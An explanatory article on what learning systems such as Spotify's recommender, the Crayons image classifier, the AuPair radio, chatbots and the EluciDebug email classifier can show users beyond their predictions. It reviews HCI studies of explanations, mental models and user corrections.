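# What Learning Systems Should Show Their Users Beyond Their Predictions

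## What can a learning system show its user besides its predictions?

Recommenders, spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots learn how to behave from data and feedback, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Some learn only before release, and others keep adapting to each user. All of them give the user an output, such as a song, a label or a paragraph of text. Their developers can also have them show other information, such as how confident the system is, what evidence it used, or what it has stored about the user. Since the early 2000s, researchers in human-computer interaction have built systems that disclose some of this information and tested whether this helps people correct or direct them better.

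Spotify's recommender learns mainly from what listeners play, skip and save, which works as long as people play what they like. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes three habits that make this data a poor guide to taste: people play music for a purpose, such as sleeping or working out, they play it for someone else, often their children, and they share accounts. A parent whose recommendations fill up with nursery rhymes can see that the recommendations are wrong but cannot tell why from the songs on the screen. The cause might be a playlist for the car or a relative on the same account, and the remedies differ. Skipping songs one at a time is slow, and the parent cannot tell whether the skips are changing anything.

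Spotify could show this listener the plays that led to a given song, or the recommender's confidence that they will like it. It could explain the recommender's general method, display the listener's profile, or predict what would change if the car playlist no longer counted. So far the company has mostly worked on the profile. Spotify describes the Taste Profile as its interpretation of a listener's taste, and since February 2023 listeners have had a button that excludes a playlist from it. A later version also lets them exclude single tracks. For three years people used these controls without being able to inspect the profile. Spotify did already offer taste summaries and playlists of a listener's top songs, so The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it describes a decade in which the service never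 told listeners what it had concluded about them. But the company makes much the same claim. Digital Trends' *Spotify finally brings Taste Profile to the US* quotes a statement in which Spotify says listeners can now see its brief interpretation of their taste for the first time.

Spotify's new feature reached adult Premium subscribers in the United States on 23 September 2026. According to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026), subscribers can read a short account of how Spotify interprets their listening and type a note asking for more or less of something. Changes usually appear within a few hours. The notes influence recommendations but cannot enforce a rule such as "never show".

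Typing such a note is an example of steering, which means deliberately changing how the learner will behave through labels, edits, settings or instructions. Skipping a song because the phone rang is not steering, although the recommender may still learn from the skip. Researchers call the first kind of signal explicit feedback and the second implicit feedback. In *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018) reviewed 19 systems described in papers published between 2012 and 2017. Eight took explicit feedback, seven took implicit feedback and four took both.

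### Crayons, where users saw only outputs

For most of the history of machine learning, people who needed a learning system worked through a specialist. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a survey of how users and learning systems interact, describes biochemists who wanted a taxonomy of protein structures. Machine-learning specialists would compute a grouping and bring it to a meeting. The biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a cluster was too small, and the specialists would adjust the parameters before the next meeting.

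Interactive machine learning shortens this loop and puts the user in it. Amershi and colleagues define it by updates that are rapid (the model changes immediately after the user's input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes), and incremental (each change is small). People with no training in machine learning can then steer the model by trial and error. Spotify's notes only partly meet this definition because they have a delay of hours.

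*Interactive machine learning* (2003), by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen of Brigham Young University, introduced the term in its title to human-computer interaction. Their tool, Crayons, shows how much a user can do by looking only at a classifier's outputs. They built it for designers who knew nothing about image processing but wanted to use a camera as an input device, for example to follow a hand. The designer loads some photographs and paints a few pixels as "skin" and a few as "background". Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels, then overlays the photographs with translucent colours that show how it classified each pixel. The designer paints over the mistakes, and Crayons retrains the classifier.

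Crayons is designed to hide from its user the features and decision tree it uses to classify pixels. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (Fails and Olsen, 2003) describes about 175 features for each pixel, mostly colour and brightness values of the pixel itself and sums of them over nearby squares up to 27 pixels wide. The tree, a branching series of threshold tests, selects the few features that separate the classes. It has to be ready within one to three seconds, so the search for each threshold covers only the middle fifth of a feature's values. This gives a somewhat worse classifier, which Fails and Olsen accepted because they expected a designer who sees mistakes at once to correct them quickly by painting.

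To test the tool, Fails and Olsen labelled every pixel of some training images by hand and asked five briefly trained people to build classifiers that agreed with those labels on 98% of pixels. All five succeeded on all four tasks. On average, they took 39 seconds to build a classifier that found a laser spot and five minutes and twenty seconds to build one that found skin; the slowest attempt took seven minutes. People who painted a little and looked at the result finished sooner than those who painted laboriously before each retraining. Four of the five said they had mainly watched what the classifier got right and wrong.

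Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five users are too few for statistical significance, and their comparison with weeks or months of hand programming rests on experience, without a control group. To determine when users had finished, the study used a special version of Crayons that computed agreement with hand-made labels, which ordinary users don't have. *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a later thesis from the same university, addresses the lack of guidance in Crayons about which pixels to label next and when the job is done. It offers techniques for suggesting pixels and an estimate of the classifier's accuracy, both of which a system can show its user besides its output.

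Showing only outputs was enough in Crayons largely because of the task. Anyone can see where a hand ends, so errors are obvious. The whole result fits on the screen, users correct a mistake exactly where it appears, and they see the effect within seconds. The parent with the nursery rhymes has almost none of these advantages. A home page shows a few dozen items out of a huge catalogue, the parent can't see the songs that the recommender wrongly left out, and the cause of the bad recommendations is somewhere in months of listening.

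Even in Crayons the user learns little about the classifier. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that users can infer the classifier's logic only from changes in its behaviour, which makes it hard to anticipate what input would improve it. Such users lack a good mental model, the picture of how a system works that people use to predict its behaviour and choose what to do. Teso and colleagues distinguish a functional mental model, which is enough to operate the system, from a structural one, which covers how it works inside. They think a functional one is often enough. A Crayons user who knows that painting over an error tends to remove it has a functional model and needs little more.

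### The kinds of disclosure

Later systems have displayed much of what Crayons hid, and language models have added forms that did not exist in 2003. The main kinds are these:

- Confidence. SelPh, a photo-editing tool that Boukhelifa and colleagues include in their review, learns a person's taste in colour and indicates how sure it is of its estimate.
- The features or evidence behind an output. For a loan decision, a display can give the weight that the applicant's job, salary and age each carried.
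- The general procedure. Kulesza and colleagues gave users of a music recommender a 15-minute tutorial on how it worked and what its controls did.
- The learned profile or weights. One text classifier in the survey by Amershi and colleagues could draw a bar chart showing that it associated the word "job" more with news than with résumés. Spotify's summary of a listener's taste is a version of this in prose.
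- Internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input. They are unreadable as they stand, so researchers train probes, simple classifiers that each read one property from the activations, and some experimental dashboards for language models display the readings beside the chat.
- Written reasoning. Many language models produce a reasoning trace, text that they write on the way to an answer, and a chatbot can show it raw or as a summary.
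- The likely effect of the user's next action. Rashid and colleagues told members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, how valuable their ratings would be to other members. Those members rated more films than members who got no such information, and most of all when the beneficiaries had tastes like their own.

These differ in how closely they are tied to the computation. The bar chart displays associations that the classifier uses. A reasoning trace is more text from the same model, which could in principle have reached its answer some other way. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the output. If a system refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but its explanation cites salary, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. An applicant who acts on it will try to raise their salary, which wasn't the reason for the refusal.

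Explanations also differ in scope. Teso and colleagues call an explanation local when it accounts for one decision and global when it summarises the logic of the whole model. "You are hearing this because you played that playlist" is local. A Taste Profile is closer to global, although it covers only what the recommender has learned about one person, not how it ranks songs. Local explanations are easier to check because the case is in front of the user, but users may overgeneralise from them. A parent who traces one nursery rhyme to the car playlist, for example, still does not know where the other nineteen came from. A global summary avoids this problem but loses detail, because anything short enough to read omits most of the model.

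A system can also let users see how it works without letting them change it, or let them change it without seeing how it works. Teso and colleagues observe that research on explanation has mostly left people as passive observers, while research on interactive learning has mostly collected their feedback without explaining anything. The loan applicant who reads which factors counted can see them but not edit them. Spotify's 2023 exclusion button let listeners make an edit but didn't show them what they were editing. When a system offers both, users' edits have to affect what it does. The design principles that Teso and colleagues take from earlier work by Kulesza include always honouring feedback, since people who find it disregarded may stop giving it, and telling users what effect it had. Spotify's notes follow these two principles only loosely, because a listener who asks for no more nursery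 rhymes may still get some and has to judge from the home feed whether the note worked.

### More transparency, better results?

Amershi and colleagues observed in a 2014 survey that users had mostly served learning systems only as oracles, or sources of correct labels, and they collected evidence that people often want a larger part. In one experiment, Stumpf and colleagues showed people paper mock-ups of an email classifier's explanations and invited any feedback that might fix its mistakes. Many of the roughly 500 pieces of feedback went beyond labels. People proposed new features, changed the importance of existing ones and altered what the system extracted from the text. The mock-ups show what people want to tell a classifier, but there was no working classifier behind them, so the experiment could not test whether the advice would have improved one. The participants in Kulesza's tutorial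 also responded well to learning the details, and those who learned more about the recommender were more satisfied with what it played.

The survey's clearest evidence that showing users more does not always help comes from two studies by Rosenthal and Dey, who wanted people to make fewer mistakes when labelling data such as strangers' emails or sensor recordings of their own physical activity. They varied what the system displayed with each request: features of the item's context, explanations of those features, the learner's own guess, and its uncertainty about the guess. In both studies, people labelled most accurately when they saw enough context and the guess, without the uncertainty. Amershi and colleagues conclude that more transparency and more control do not automatically produce better systems, and that some users in some situations may not want them. Their survey shows that whether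 disclosure helps depends on what the system discloses and to whom. It does not establish how often disclosure helps, because they chose case studies to illustrate the user's role and did not attempt an exhaustive review.

Whether showing users more than predictions helps also depends on what researchers count as helping. Studies in this field measure four outcomes. The first is whether the user's mental model is right, which researchers can test by having people predict or explain the system's behaviour. The second is the quality of the resulting system, such as the 98% agreement in Crayons. The third is the quality of the decisions people make with a system's outputs. Relying on an output means acting on it, which is overreliance when the output is wrong. Reliance differs from trust, an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. For example, a loan officer may distrust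 a credit score and follow it anyway because the queue is long. The fourth outcome is satisfaction. When Vig, Sen and Riedl let MovieLens users answer a recommendation with requests like "less violent", 89% said they liked the feature, but this does not establish whether anyone found a better film.

A gain on one measure can come with a loss on another. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had people teach concepts to a robot by example, and compared a robot that waited for examples with one that kept asking about the cases most useful to it. The robot that asked questions learned faster, but its teachers found the constant questions annoying, their understanding of how it learned got worse, and some reported that they had "turn[ed] their brain off". Measuring only learning speed would have missed these problems. When the robot asked only some of the time, it learned just as fast and people liked it better,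 so the conflict was partly due to the timing of the questions.

Researchers disagree about whether users should understand the learner. Boukhelifa and colleagues cite a study of ForceSPIRE, a tool that arranges documents on a screen and learns from how an analyst moves them. Its developers took it as a sign of success when analysts forgot they were giving information to an algorithm and thought only about the documents.

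## How much must users know about a learner to correct it?

Some researchers, unlike ForceSPIRE's developers, expect people to correct a learner better when they know how it works, because they can reason about why it went wrong and which control will fix it. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested this view in *Tell Me More?* (2012) with AuPair, an internet radio service they built for the experiment. Listeners start a station by naming an artist. They can then rate songs, ask for something more energetic, tell the station to prefer or avoid music that fits a description, or rule out a decade.

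Someone who knows what these controls do has a functional mental model of AuPair. A structural model also covers what the recommender does with the input. A listener with only a functional model has no reason to expect that asking for "Merseybeat" steers AuPair more effectively than asking for "oldies". AuPair finds similar artists with tf-idf, a standard measure of how much a word reveals. In its usual form, tf-idf multiplies how often a word describes an artist by the logarithm of the total number of artists divided by the number that the word describes. If "oldies" described 1,000 of AuPair's 5,300 artists and "Merseybeat" described 20, the logarithms would be about 1.7 and 5.6, so each use of "Merseybeat" would count more than three times as much.

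### The AuPair experiment

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 62 people aged 18 to 35, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science, and split them at random into two groups. One group of 32 had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair. The other 30 had the same tutorial plus 15 minutes on how the recommender judges that artists are similar, which acoustic features it extracts from audio files, and where its descriptive words come from. Everyone then used AuPair at home and returned on the fifth day for a second round of questions.

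The researchers measured how sound participants' mental models were, meaning how accurately they reflected the system, by asking six multiple-choice questions on the first day and again on the fifth. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Participants also reported how many of the answers they could rule out, which gave a confidence value from 1 to 4. The researchers multiplied this value by +1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, then added the results for the six questions.

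Suppose a listener answers four questions correctly with confidence 4, 3, 3 and 2, and two wrongly with confidence 4 and 1. The correct answers add 12 points and the wrong ones subtract 5, for a score of 7. If the listener had been fully confident in both wrong answers, the score would have been 4. Scores range from −24, for someone who is always certain and always wrong, to +24. Because the questions ask which action to take, they test structural knowledge only where it helps with steering.

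The long-tutorial group scored higher than the short-tutorial group on the first day (p = .004) and on the fifth (p < .001), and the results were nearly identical when the researchers ignored confidence and counted only right and wrong answers. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so using AuPair did not by itself teach people how to steer it. But the short-tutorial group's average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about level with the long-tutorial group's 5.3, even though the long-tutorial group knew more.

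The extra material also seems to have done no harm. The two groups reported similar mental effort and frustration. People in the short-tutorial group complained that AuPair was "confusing" and "complex", while those who had learned how it worked were more likely to call it "simplistic". Twenty-two of the 30 people in the long-tutorial group became more confident in their ability to use unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 in the short-tutorial group. Kulesza and colleagues report the first figure as significant, but they tested it against an even split. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about .06.

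### Did better understanding lead to better music?

Only the listener can judge whether a station suits their taste, so the researchers asked people how satisfied they were with their playlists. The groups did not differ significantly (p = .129), and the soundness of a person's mental model at the end did not predict their satisfaction either (p = .272). People whose mental model scores rose most between the first day and the fifth tended to be more satisfied, but the link was marginal (p = .053) and accounted for about 6% of the variation. There was slightly firmer evidence that people who improved more felt adjusting the station was worth the effort (p = .041), and those who improved most spent less time on the task.

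The paper's abstract nevertheless describes those who improved most as "significantly more likely to make the recommender operate to their satisfaction", and later authors have gone further. The survey by Amershi and colleagues relies on this marginal result to link learning with satisfaction. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) cites the AuPair study for the claim that satisfaction improves when mental models are more accurate. Kulesza and colleagues looked for that relationship and did not find it. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024) cites the study as evidence that accurate mental models generally lead to more successful interactions.

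Even a firm correlation would not have shown what caused what, because the researchers randomly assigned only the tutorials, not how much each listener improved. Listeners whose steering went well may have learned from it, or keen listeners may have both learned more and enjoyed their stations more. Kulesza and colleagues argue against the idea that steering produced the understanding. In the long-tutorial group, people who improved more also performed more actions, such as giving feedback or inspecting a song's features (r = .39), but the short-tutorial group showed no such link (r = .01). With groups this small, though, a standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about .13. Even if the difference is real, it may only mean that the long tutorial prepared people to learn from steering.

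The experiment doesn't show that knowing how a recommender works is useless, either. AuPair's library held about 5,300 artists when Pandora, a commercial rival, had over 80,000. Some participants complained that it lacked the music they wanted, which they couldn't have found by steering the recommender better. The experiment does show that ordinary users can learn how a recommender works in 15 minutes and remember it for at least five days. It is still unclear whether this knowledge gets them better recommendations.

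### Is it better to explain everything roughly or one thing exactly?

Few services can give every user a tutor, so *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examines what written explanations should contain. It distinguishes soundness, how truthful each part of an explanation is, from completeness, how much of the system the explanation describes. Replacing a complicated calculation with a simple rule makes an explanation less sound, while accurately describing only part of the calculation makes it less complete.

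Their new recommender had more parts to explain than AuPair. Participants named five artists, and the recommender found the 15 people with the most similar listening among about 200,000 users of Last.fm, a music site. It took 20 more artists from those people's favourites. Then 100 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of songs, voted on whether the participant would like songs by those artists. The eight songs with the most certain predictions became the playlist.

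Seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, listened to their playlists with paper explanations in front of them. All of them saw a list of the song features that the recommender could use. The rest depended on which of four conditions they were in:

| Explanation | Why this song? | Other information | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and broad | Four of the 100 real trees | 15 similar listeners, certainty, overview of the whole process | Three of the four highest scores |
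| Simplified and broad | A rule using one feature | 15 similar listeners, certainty, overview of the whole process | Second-highest average |
| Medium on both | One tree that approximates the 100 | 10 similar listeners, certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Exact and narrow | Four of the 100 real trees | 5 similar listeners | Among the lowest scores |

After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it, and they completed a questionnaire at the end. The score for understanding was the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The best participant scored 8.4.

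Completeness mattered more than soundness, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium explanations to do best and the exact and broad ones to overload people. More participants understood how the system chose artists as completeness increased, and fewer did as soundness increased. The exact song explanations seem to have drawn attention away from everything else. People who had them looked at the overview about half as often as people with the simplified rule, and expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the other participants. Not every addition helped; only two people ever mentioned the certainty figure.

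Simplifying the explanations reduced participants' trust in them. The one-feature rule was repeatedly based on loudness, and one participant could not see why it never used energy. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations all came from people who saw this rule, while those with exact and broad explanations trusted theirs most. Doubting the rule also led people to think, wrongly, that the explanations left out important information.

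Each condition had only four or five people, so the ranking is a lead for further research. The scoring also favours breadth, since someone who has read about more parts of the system has more correct things to say. The "simplified and broad" explanation was mostly accurate. It simplified only the reason for each song, and its overview, similar listeners and list of features were the same as in the exact version. The study measured understanding, and participants could not correct anything. It found a slightly negative relationship between understanding and satisfaction with the recommendations, although people cite AuPair for a positive one. Kulesza and colleagues later built EluciDebug, a text classifier whose explanations users can edit, to connect understanding to correction.

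A rough account of the whole system will probably still help users more than an exact account of one part, because users have to work out which part caused a mistake before they can fix it. A parent whose music service keeps playing nursery rhymes could learn from a rough overview that the service finds people with similar listening and recommends their favourites, which points to the car playlist as the cause. An exact account of how the service scored one nursery rhyme on loudness and tempo would not explain why the service was considering children's music at all.

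The same reasoning suggests that a simplified account will fail when the parent has found the right part and needs to know what will change it. A false simplification there leads to the wrong correction. A parent who believes the one-feature rule will ask for quieter songs, and little may change because the real trees combine loudness with about six other features. A system could start with the overview and offer exact detail on request, but users must be able to tell which parts are simplified.

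An overview also has to match an idea that people already have. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that people can predict an algorithm's behavior, however complicated it is inside, if its underlying concept comes readily to mind (available), holds together as a single idea (compact), and is applied much as they would apply it (aligned). A language model that ranks political posts above others meets all three conditions, but an algorithm that simply counts first-person pronouns may not, because few readers would think to look for pronouns.

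To test the theory, they showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of the ranking, and asked which of two new posts the algorithm would put higher. Predictions were most accurate for algorithms that met all three conditions and close to chance for those that failed any of them. The alignment condition is less informative than it looks, because people who apply a concept as the algorithm does will almost by definition predict its rankings well. But the results show that people can form an accurate functional model from outputs alone, even when nobody could explain the system's workings to them in 15 minutes. Correcting a system takes more than predicting it, though. Participants could not change the feed, and someone who can tell that it favours angry posts may still not know how to stop it from doing so.

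### Telling people what a chatbot can do

Chatbots and voice assistants accept almost any request and display few controls, so users have to guess what these systems can do. Researchers who study them often call a user's knowledge of what a system can do a "mental model". *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the term as an understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and error boundaries. A person could have this understanding without knowing anything about how the system works.

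People often misjudge what AI systems can do. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews research that found people tend to overestimate AI agents, but underestimate them if their first experience exposes a weakness. They also tend to decide that a language model either can or cannot do something, with no middle ground. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some people trying AI agents for the first time typed only the first step of a task, expecting to continue from there, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. They learned about the agents by trial and error, and their understanding remained incomplete and tied to the task at hand.

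An obvious remedy is for the system to tell people what it can do. *Transparent Conversational Agents* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a voice assistant that helps people find recipes. When the basic version did not understand a request, it said only that and asked the user to repeat it. The other version explained what had gone wrong and mentioned its abilities when they became relevant. For example, if someone added three ingredients one at a time, it told them they could name several at once. The researchers recruited 56 people and analysed data from 52, each of whom used one version three times.

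After every conversation, participants judged whether the assistant had each of six capabilities, four real and two invented. A correct judgement earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, so scores could range from −6 to 6. Being told about capabilities made no significant difference to scores. The average after the third conversation was 3.73 with the informative assistant and 3.69 with the basic one. Scores rose significantly over the three conversations with both assistants.

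People did make significantly longer requests to the informative assistant, averaging 5.6 words against 4.8. Reimann and colleagues suggest that people were using the assistant more efficiently without knowing more about it. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) similarly found that people spoke in longer sentences when a robot in a restaurant scenario told them, unprompted, what it could do. The recipe questionnaire may have missed what people learned. The researchers chose its six items from a list of 22 possible capabilities, which did not include naming several ingredients at once, the tip that best explains the longer requests. With only 52 people, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

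Use alone improved people's mental models of the recipe assistant but not of AuPair, most likely because the assistant gave clearer feedback. When someone asks it for vegetarian recipes, it either filters the list or doesn't, and the result is as visible as when Crayons recolours the picture after each stroke of paint. A listener who tells AuPair to prefer garage rock hears one song at a time, and any of those songs might have come up anyway. Even with the recipe assistant, use taught people more about what it could do than about what it couldn't. Participants said they knew that it had a capability in 70% of cases where they had already encountered it, but for capabilities it lacked, their most common answer was "I do not know". One participant asked it to read a recipe aloud, got no result, and could not tell whether it was unable to or had misheard. The assistant sometimes added to the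 confusion by repeating a request it could not fulfil. Someone who asked for a winter recipe with carrots might hear both words back, although it could filter only for carrots.

Degachi and colleagues tested disclosing a chatbot's workings as well as its abilities. They gave 16 regular users of AI search four versions of a search chatbot. The plainest showed only its answer, and the other three successively added a list of sources, the query the chatbot had sent to the search engine, and a yes-or-no label stating whether the sources contained the answer. Most participants' mental models were too abstract to explain what had happened in a particular search. The additions made the chatbot easier to interpret only for people whose mental models were already more complete, and satisfaction fell. The participants came from the researchers' own network and rated their technical knowledge at 8 out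 of 10 on average, and nearly all who gave their education had a master's degree. If even they need prior knowledge to benefit from seeing a search query, the general public probably needs it more.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much better informed, as simply using the system did for AuPair's short-tutorial group. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the language model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

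Another approach is to adapt the system to what people already believe. Vanderlyn and colleagues asked 63 people what they expected of chatbots before giving them questions about business travel to resolve. Some expected a single direct answer and others a series of questions. Each participant then used one of three chatbots: one that always answered at once, one that always worked through its full list of questions, and one that used the wording of the request to determine how much to ask. People who expected a longer exchange succeeded less often with the chatbot that answered at once. The adaptive chatbot resolved 77% of its conversations, compared with 57% for the one that answered immediately and 44% for the one that asked everything. Its users did not have to learn anything about it first, but part of its advantage may be that it was a better chatbot regardless of what users expected.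 On questions that depended on personal details, where an immediate answer is often wrong, it succeeded 58% of the time and the other two no more than 25%.

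## Does letting users edit a model's reasons improve the model?

If an email program keeps filing job applications under news, the user can move each one by hand and wait for the program to learn. But if the program shows that it chose news because the messages contain the word "job", the user can correct that reason instead. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) use the term explanatory debugging for this process, in which the system explains a prediction and the user corrects the explanation. Much of the research uses text classifiers because their features are words that anyone can read.

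### What happens when a user changes one word

Naive Bayes, a standard method of classifying text, counts how often each word occurs in each category of its training messages. To classify a new message, it takes a category's prior (the share of training messages in that category) and multiplies it by the probability of each word in the message, given the category. If word w occurs f times in message d, then for category c

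Pr(c | d) ∝ Pr(c) × ∏ Pr(w | c)^f

where the product runs over all the words. The category with the highest result wins. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent evidence, so "job" and "interview" both count in full although they often occur together.

With two categories, it is easier to think in odds. Suppose a classifier sorts mail into news and résumés and learned from equal numbers of each, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The word "job" multiplies the odds of news by 2, and "experience" multiplies them by 2/3. A message containing both words, and no others that the classifier uses, has odds of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 in favour of news, which is a probability of 57%. But the message is a job application. The user sees that "job" counts towards news and reverses its weight, so that it multiplies the odds of news by 1/2. The odds are now 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%, and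 the message moves to the résumé folder.

The edit also affects every other message that contains "job". An article about employment figures might contain both "job" and "election", and "election" favours news by 2 to 1. Before the edit, the article's odds of being news were 2 × 2 = 4, or an 80% probability. They are now 1/2 × 2 = 1, or 50%, so the classifier has no basis for choosing a folder. The user wasn't looking at this article and may never learn what happened to it. Labelling the first message as a résumé would have changed the classifier much less. It would have added one to the résumé counts for "job" and "experience", and with more than a handful of training messages, neither ratio would have changed much.

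### What do people want to correct?

*Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2007) reports the study with paper mock-ups that later produced the figure of about 500 pieces of feedback. Thirteen students received printed emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose mail is public, each with a predicted folder and an explanation. The explanation was either the rule that determined the folder, a list of the most influential words, or a similar message from the same folder.

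The figure of 500 is high because it counts every remark that the researchers coded. Of the 499 remarks, 94 were compliments, 85 showed that a participant had understood an explanation and 41 showed that one had not. Only 161 proposed a change, and another 100 criticised an explanation without proposing one. The researchers broke these two groups down further and counted 331 suggestions. Of these, 53% were for the classifier to use different words, and 12% were for it to give a word more or less weight. The rest were harder to act on. One participant wanted replies to go into the same folder as the message they answered, which a classifier that reads one message at a time cannot do. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could use roughly half of the suggestions, some of them only with a source of common-sense knowledge about which words belong to which topic.

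Some participants complained about faults the classifier did not have. One objected to an explanation that gave "points" as the only word two messages had in common. The classifier had used all the words in the message, but the explanation listed only the shared words with the highest weights. Incomplete explanations like this can lead users to try to fix the wrong thing.

*Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues, 2008) followed with a working prototype that let people give feedback on keywords in real time. Offline tests suggested that even simple corrections could raise accuracy, but some people's corrections made their classifiers worse. The algorithm also blended each user-set weight with its own estimate, so the result could be far from what the user had asked for. This frustrated people because the program did not seem to follow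 their instructions.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, responded with a design that follows the user's edits closely. Users can ask nine questions, such as "Why will this message be filed to Systems?" or why it won't go to another folder. Some answers are bar charts with a bar for each word, placed between "Required" and "Forbidden". Dragging a bar changes the word's weight. The program immediately recalculates its prediction for every message in the inbox and marks in red those whose prediction changed, so a user who edited "job" would see whether the edit moved the employment article to another folder.

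Eleven pairs of students with no background in computer science had 40 minutes to sort 50 Enron messages into five folders, each of which already held 20 examples. The students in each pair talked to each other as they worked. Dragging a message into a folder did not train the classifier, so they could improve it only by editing its weights. On average, a pair ran into 29 difficulties and filed 16 messages.

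The most common difficulty, at 40% of the total, was choosing what to change. The messages contained about 6,000 different words, and a pair could go through "interview", "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" without settling on any of them. Another 28% concerned the effects of an edit, such as why several predictions had changed at once or why none had. One pair set "resume" to "Required" and then asked, "Why didn't it change it?" Only 12% concerned deciding which way or how far to move a bar. The difficulties were as frequent at the end of the session as at the beginning. Of participants' requests for information, 42% were for concrete advice on which words to adjust, by how much, and with what result.

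The study had no comparison group and did not test accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether the edits improved the model. It does show that people can understand a control and still not know where to use it. An interface that displays all 6,000 weights is complete, but users have to search through them for the ones to change.

### EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues used these lessons in EluciDebug, an email program built on two principles, explainability and correctability. Explainability means that explanations should be sound and as complete as possible without overwhelming the user. Correctability means that users should be able to change an explanation directly and reverse any change. The system should also always honour their feedback and show them the effect of each change, however small.

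EluciDebug starts with only the ten words that best separate its two folders, to avoid overwhelming users. In offline tests, raising the number to 50 did not improve accuracy. For each message, a word cloud shows which of these words influenced the prediction and how strongly. A chart shows the number of messages in each folder, which determines the prior. A second display lists all the words in use, with a bar for each folder. Users can add or remove words, drag the bars, and undo as many changes as they like. Arrows show whether the classifier's confidence in each prediction rose or fell, and a grey background marks messages whose predicted folder has changed.

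Honouring an edit takes some arithmetic. Naive Bayes estimates the probability of a word in a folder as

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (Σp + ΣF)

where F is how often the word occurs in that folder's training messages, p is a small number of imaginary occurrences, usually 1, and the sums run over all the words in use. The imaginary occurrences are there to stop a word that has never appeared in a folder from getting a probability of zero. EluciDebug uses them to store the user's opinion. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 90 times in all in the hockey folder, and "stanley" accounts for 4 of those. Its probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 90) = 5%. If the user drags the bar up until p is 15, the probability becomes 19/114, or about 17%. As the user labels more messages, F grows and would gradually drown out a fixed p, so EluciDebug increases p in proportion.

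To test the program, the researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience and gave them 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible. The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball. Each folder started with five messages, and another 1,185 had no labels. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages the classifier puts in a category that belong there with the share of messages belonging in that category that it finds.

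| Average per person | Labels only | Labels and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | none | 61 |
| F1 of the classifier they used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 when recalculated with every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

People who could edit words got better classifiers with fewer actions than people who could only label. Each of their actions improved F1 by 0.34 percentage points on average, compared with 0.16 in the label-only group. The people who could edit words also found the program more helpful and reported no more effort.

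The fourth row of the table reverses the result. The classifier that people worked with used only a few words, because a longer list would have been hard to read. Ordinary text classifiers have no such limit. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages and ignored all edits, the group that had only labelled scored well above the group that had edited. Even so, the editing group's score was 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 they had reached with their edits. For this task, then, a conventional classifier could have done at least as well with the editing group's 47 labels alone. The short word list made the explanations readable but reduced accuracy.

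The labelling group ended up ahead because there was plenty to label and labels were easy to give, but it was never ahead after the same number of actions, even with the full vocabulary. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a folder for her office sports pool. She has too few messages to train it, and the hockey season may end before she has more, but she can type in the relevant words today. However, editing tools may draw people away from labelling when labelling would serve them better. Three people in the editing group labelled nothing, and the group's average of 47 labels was below the labelling group's minimum of 56.

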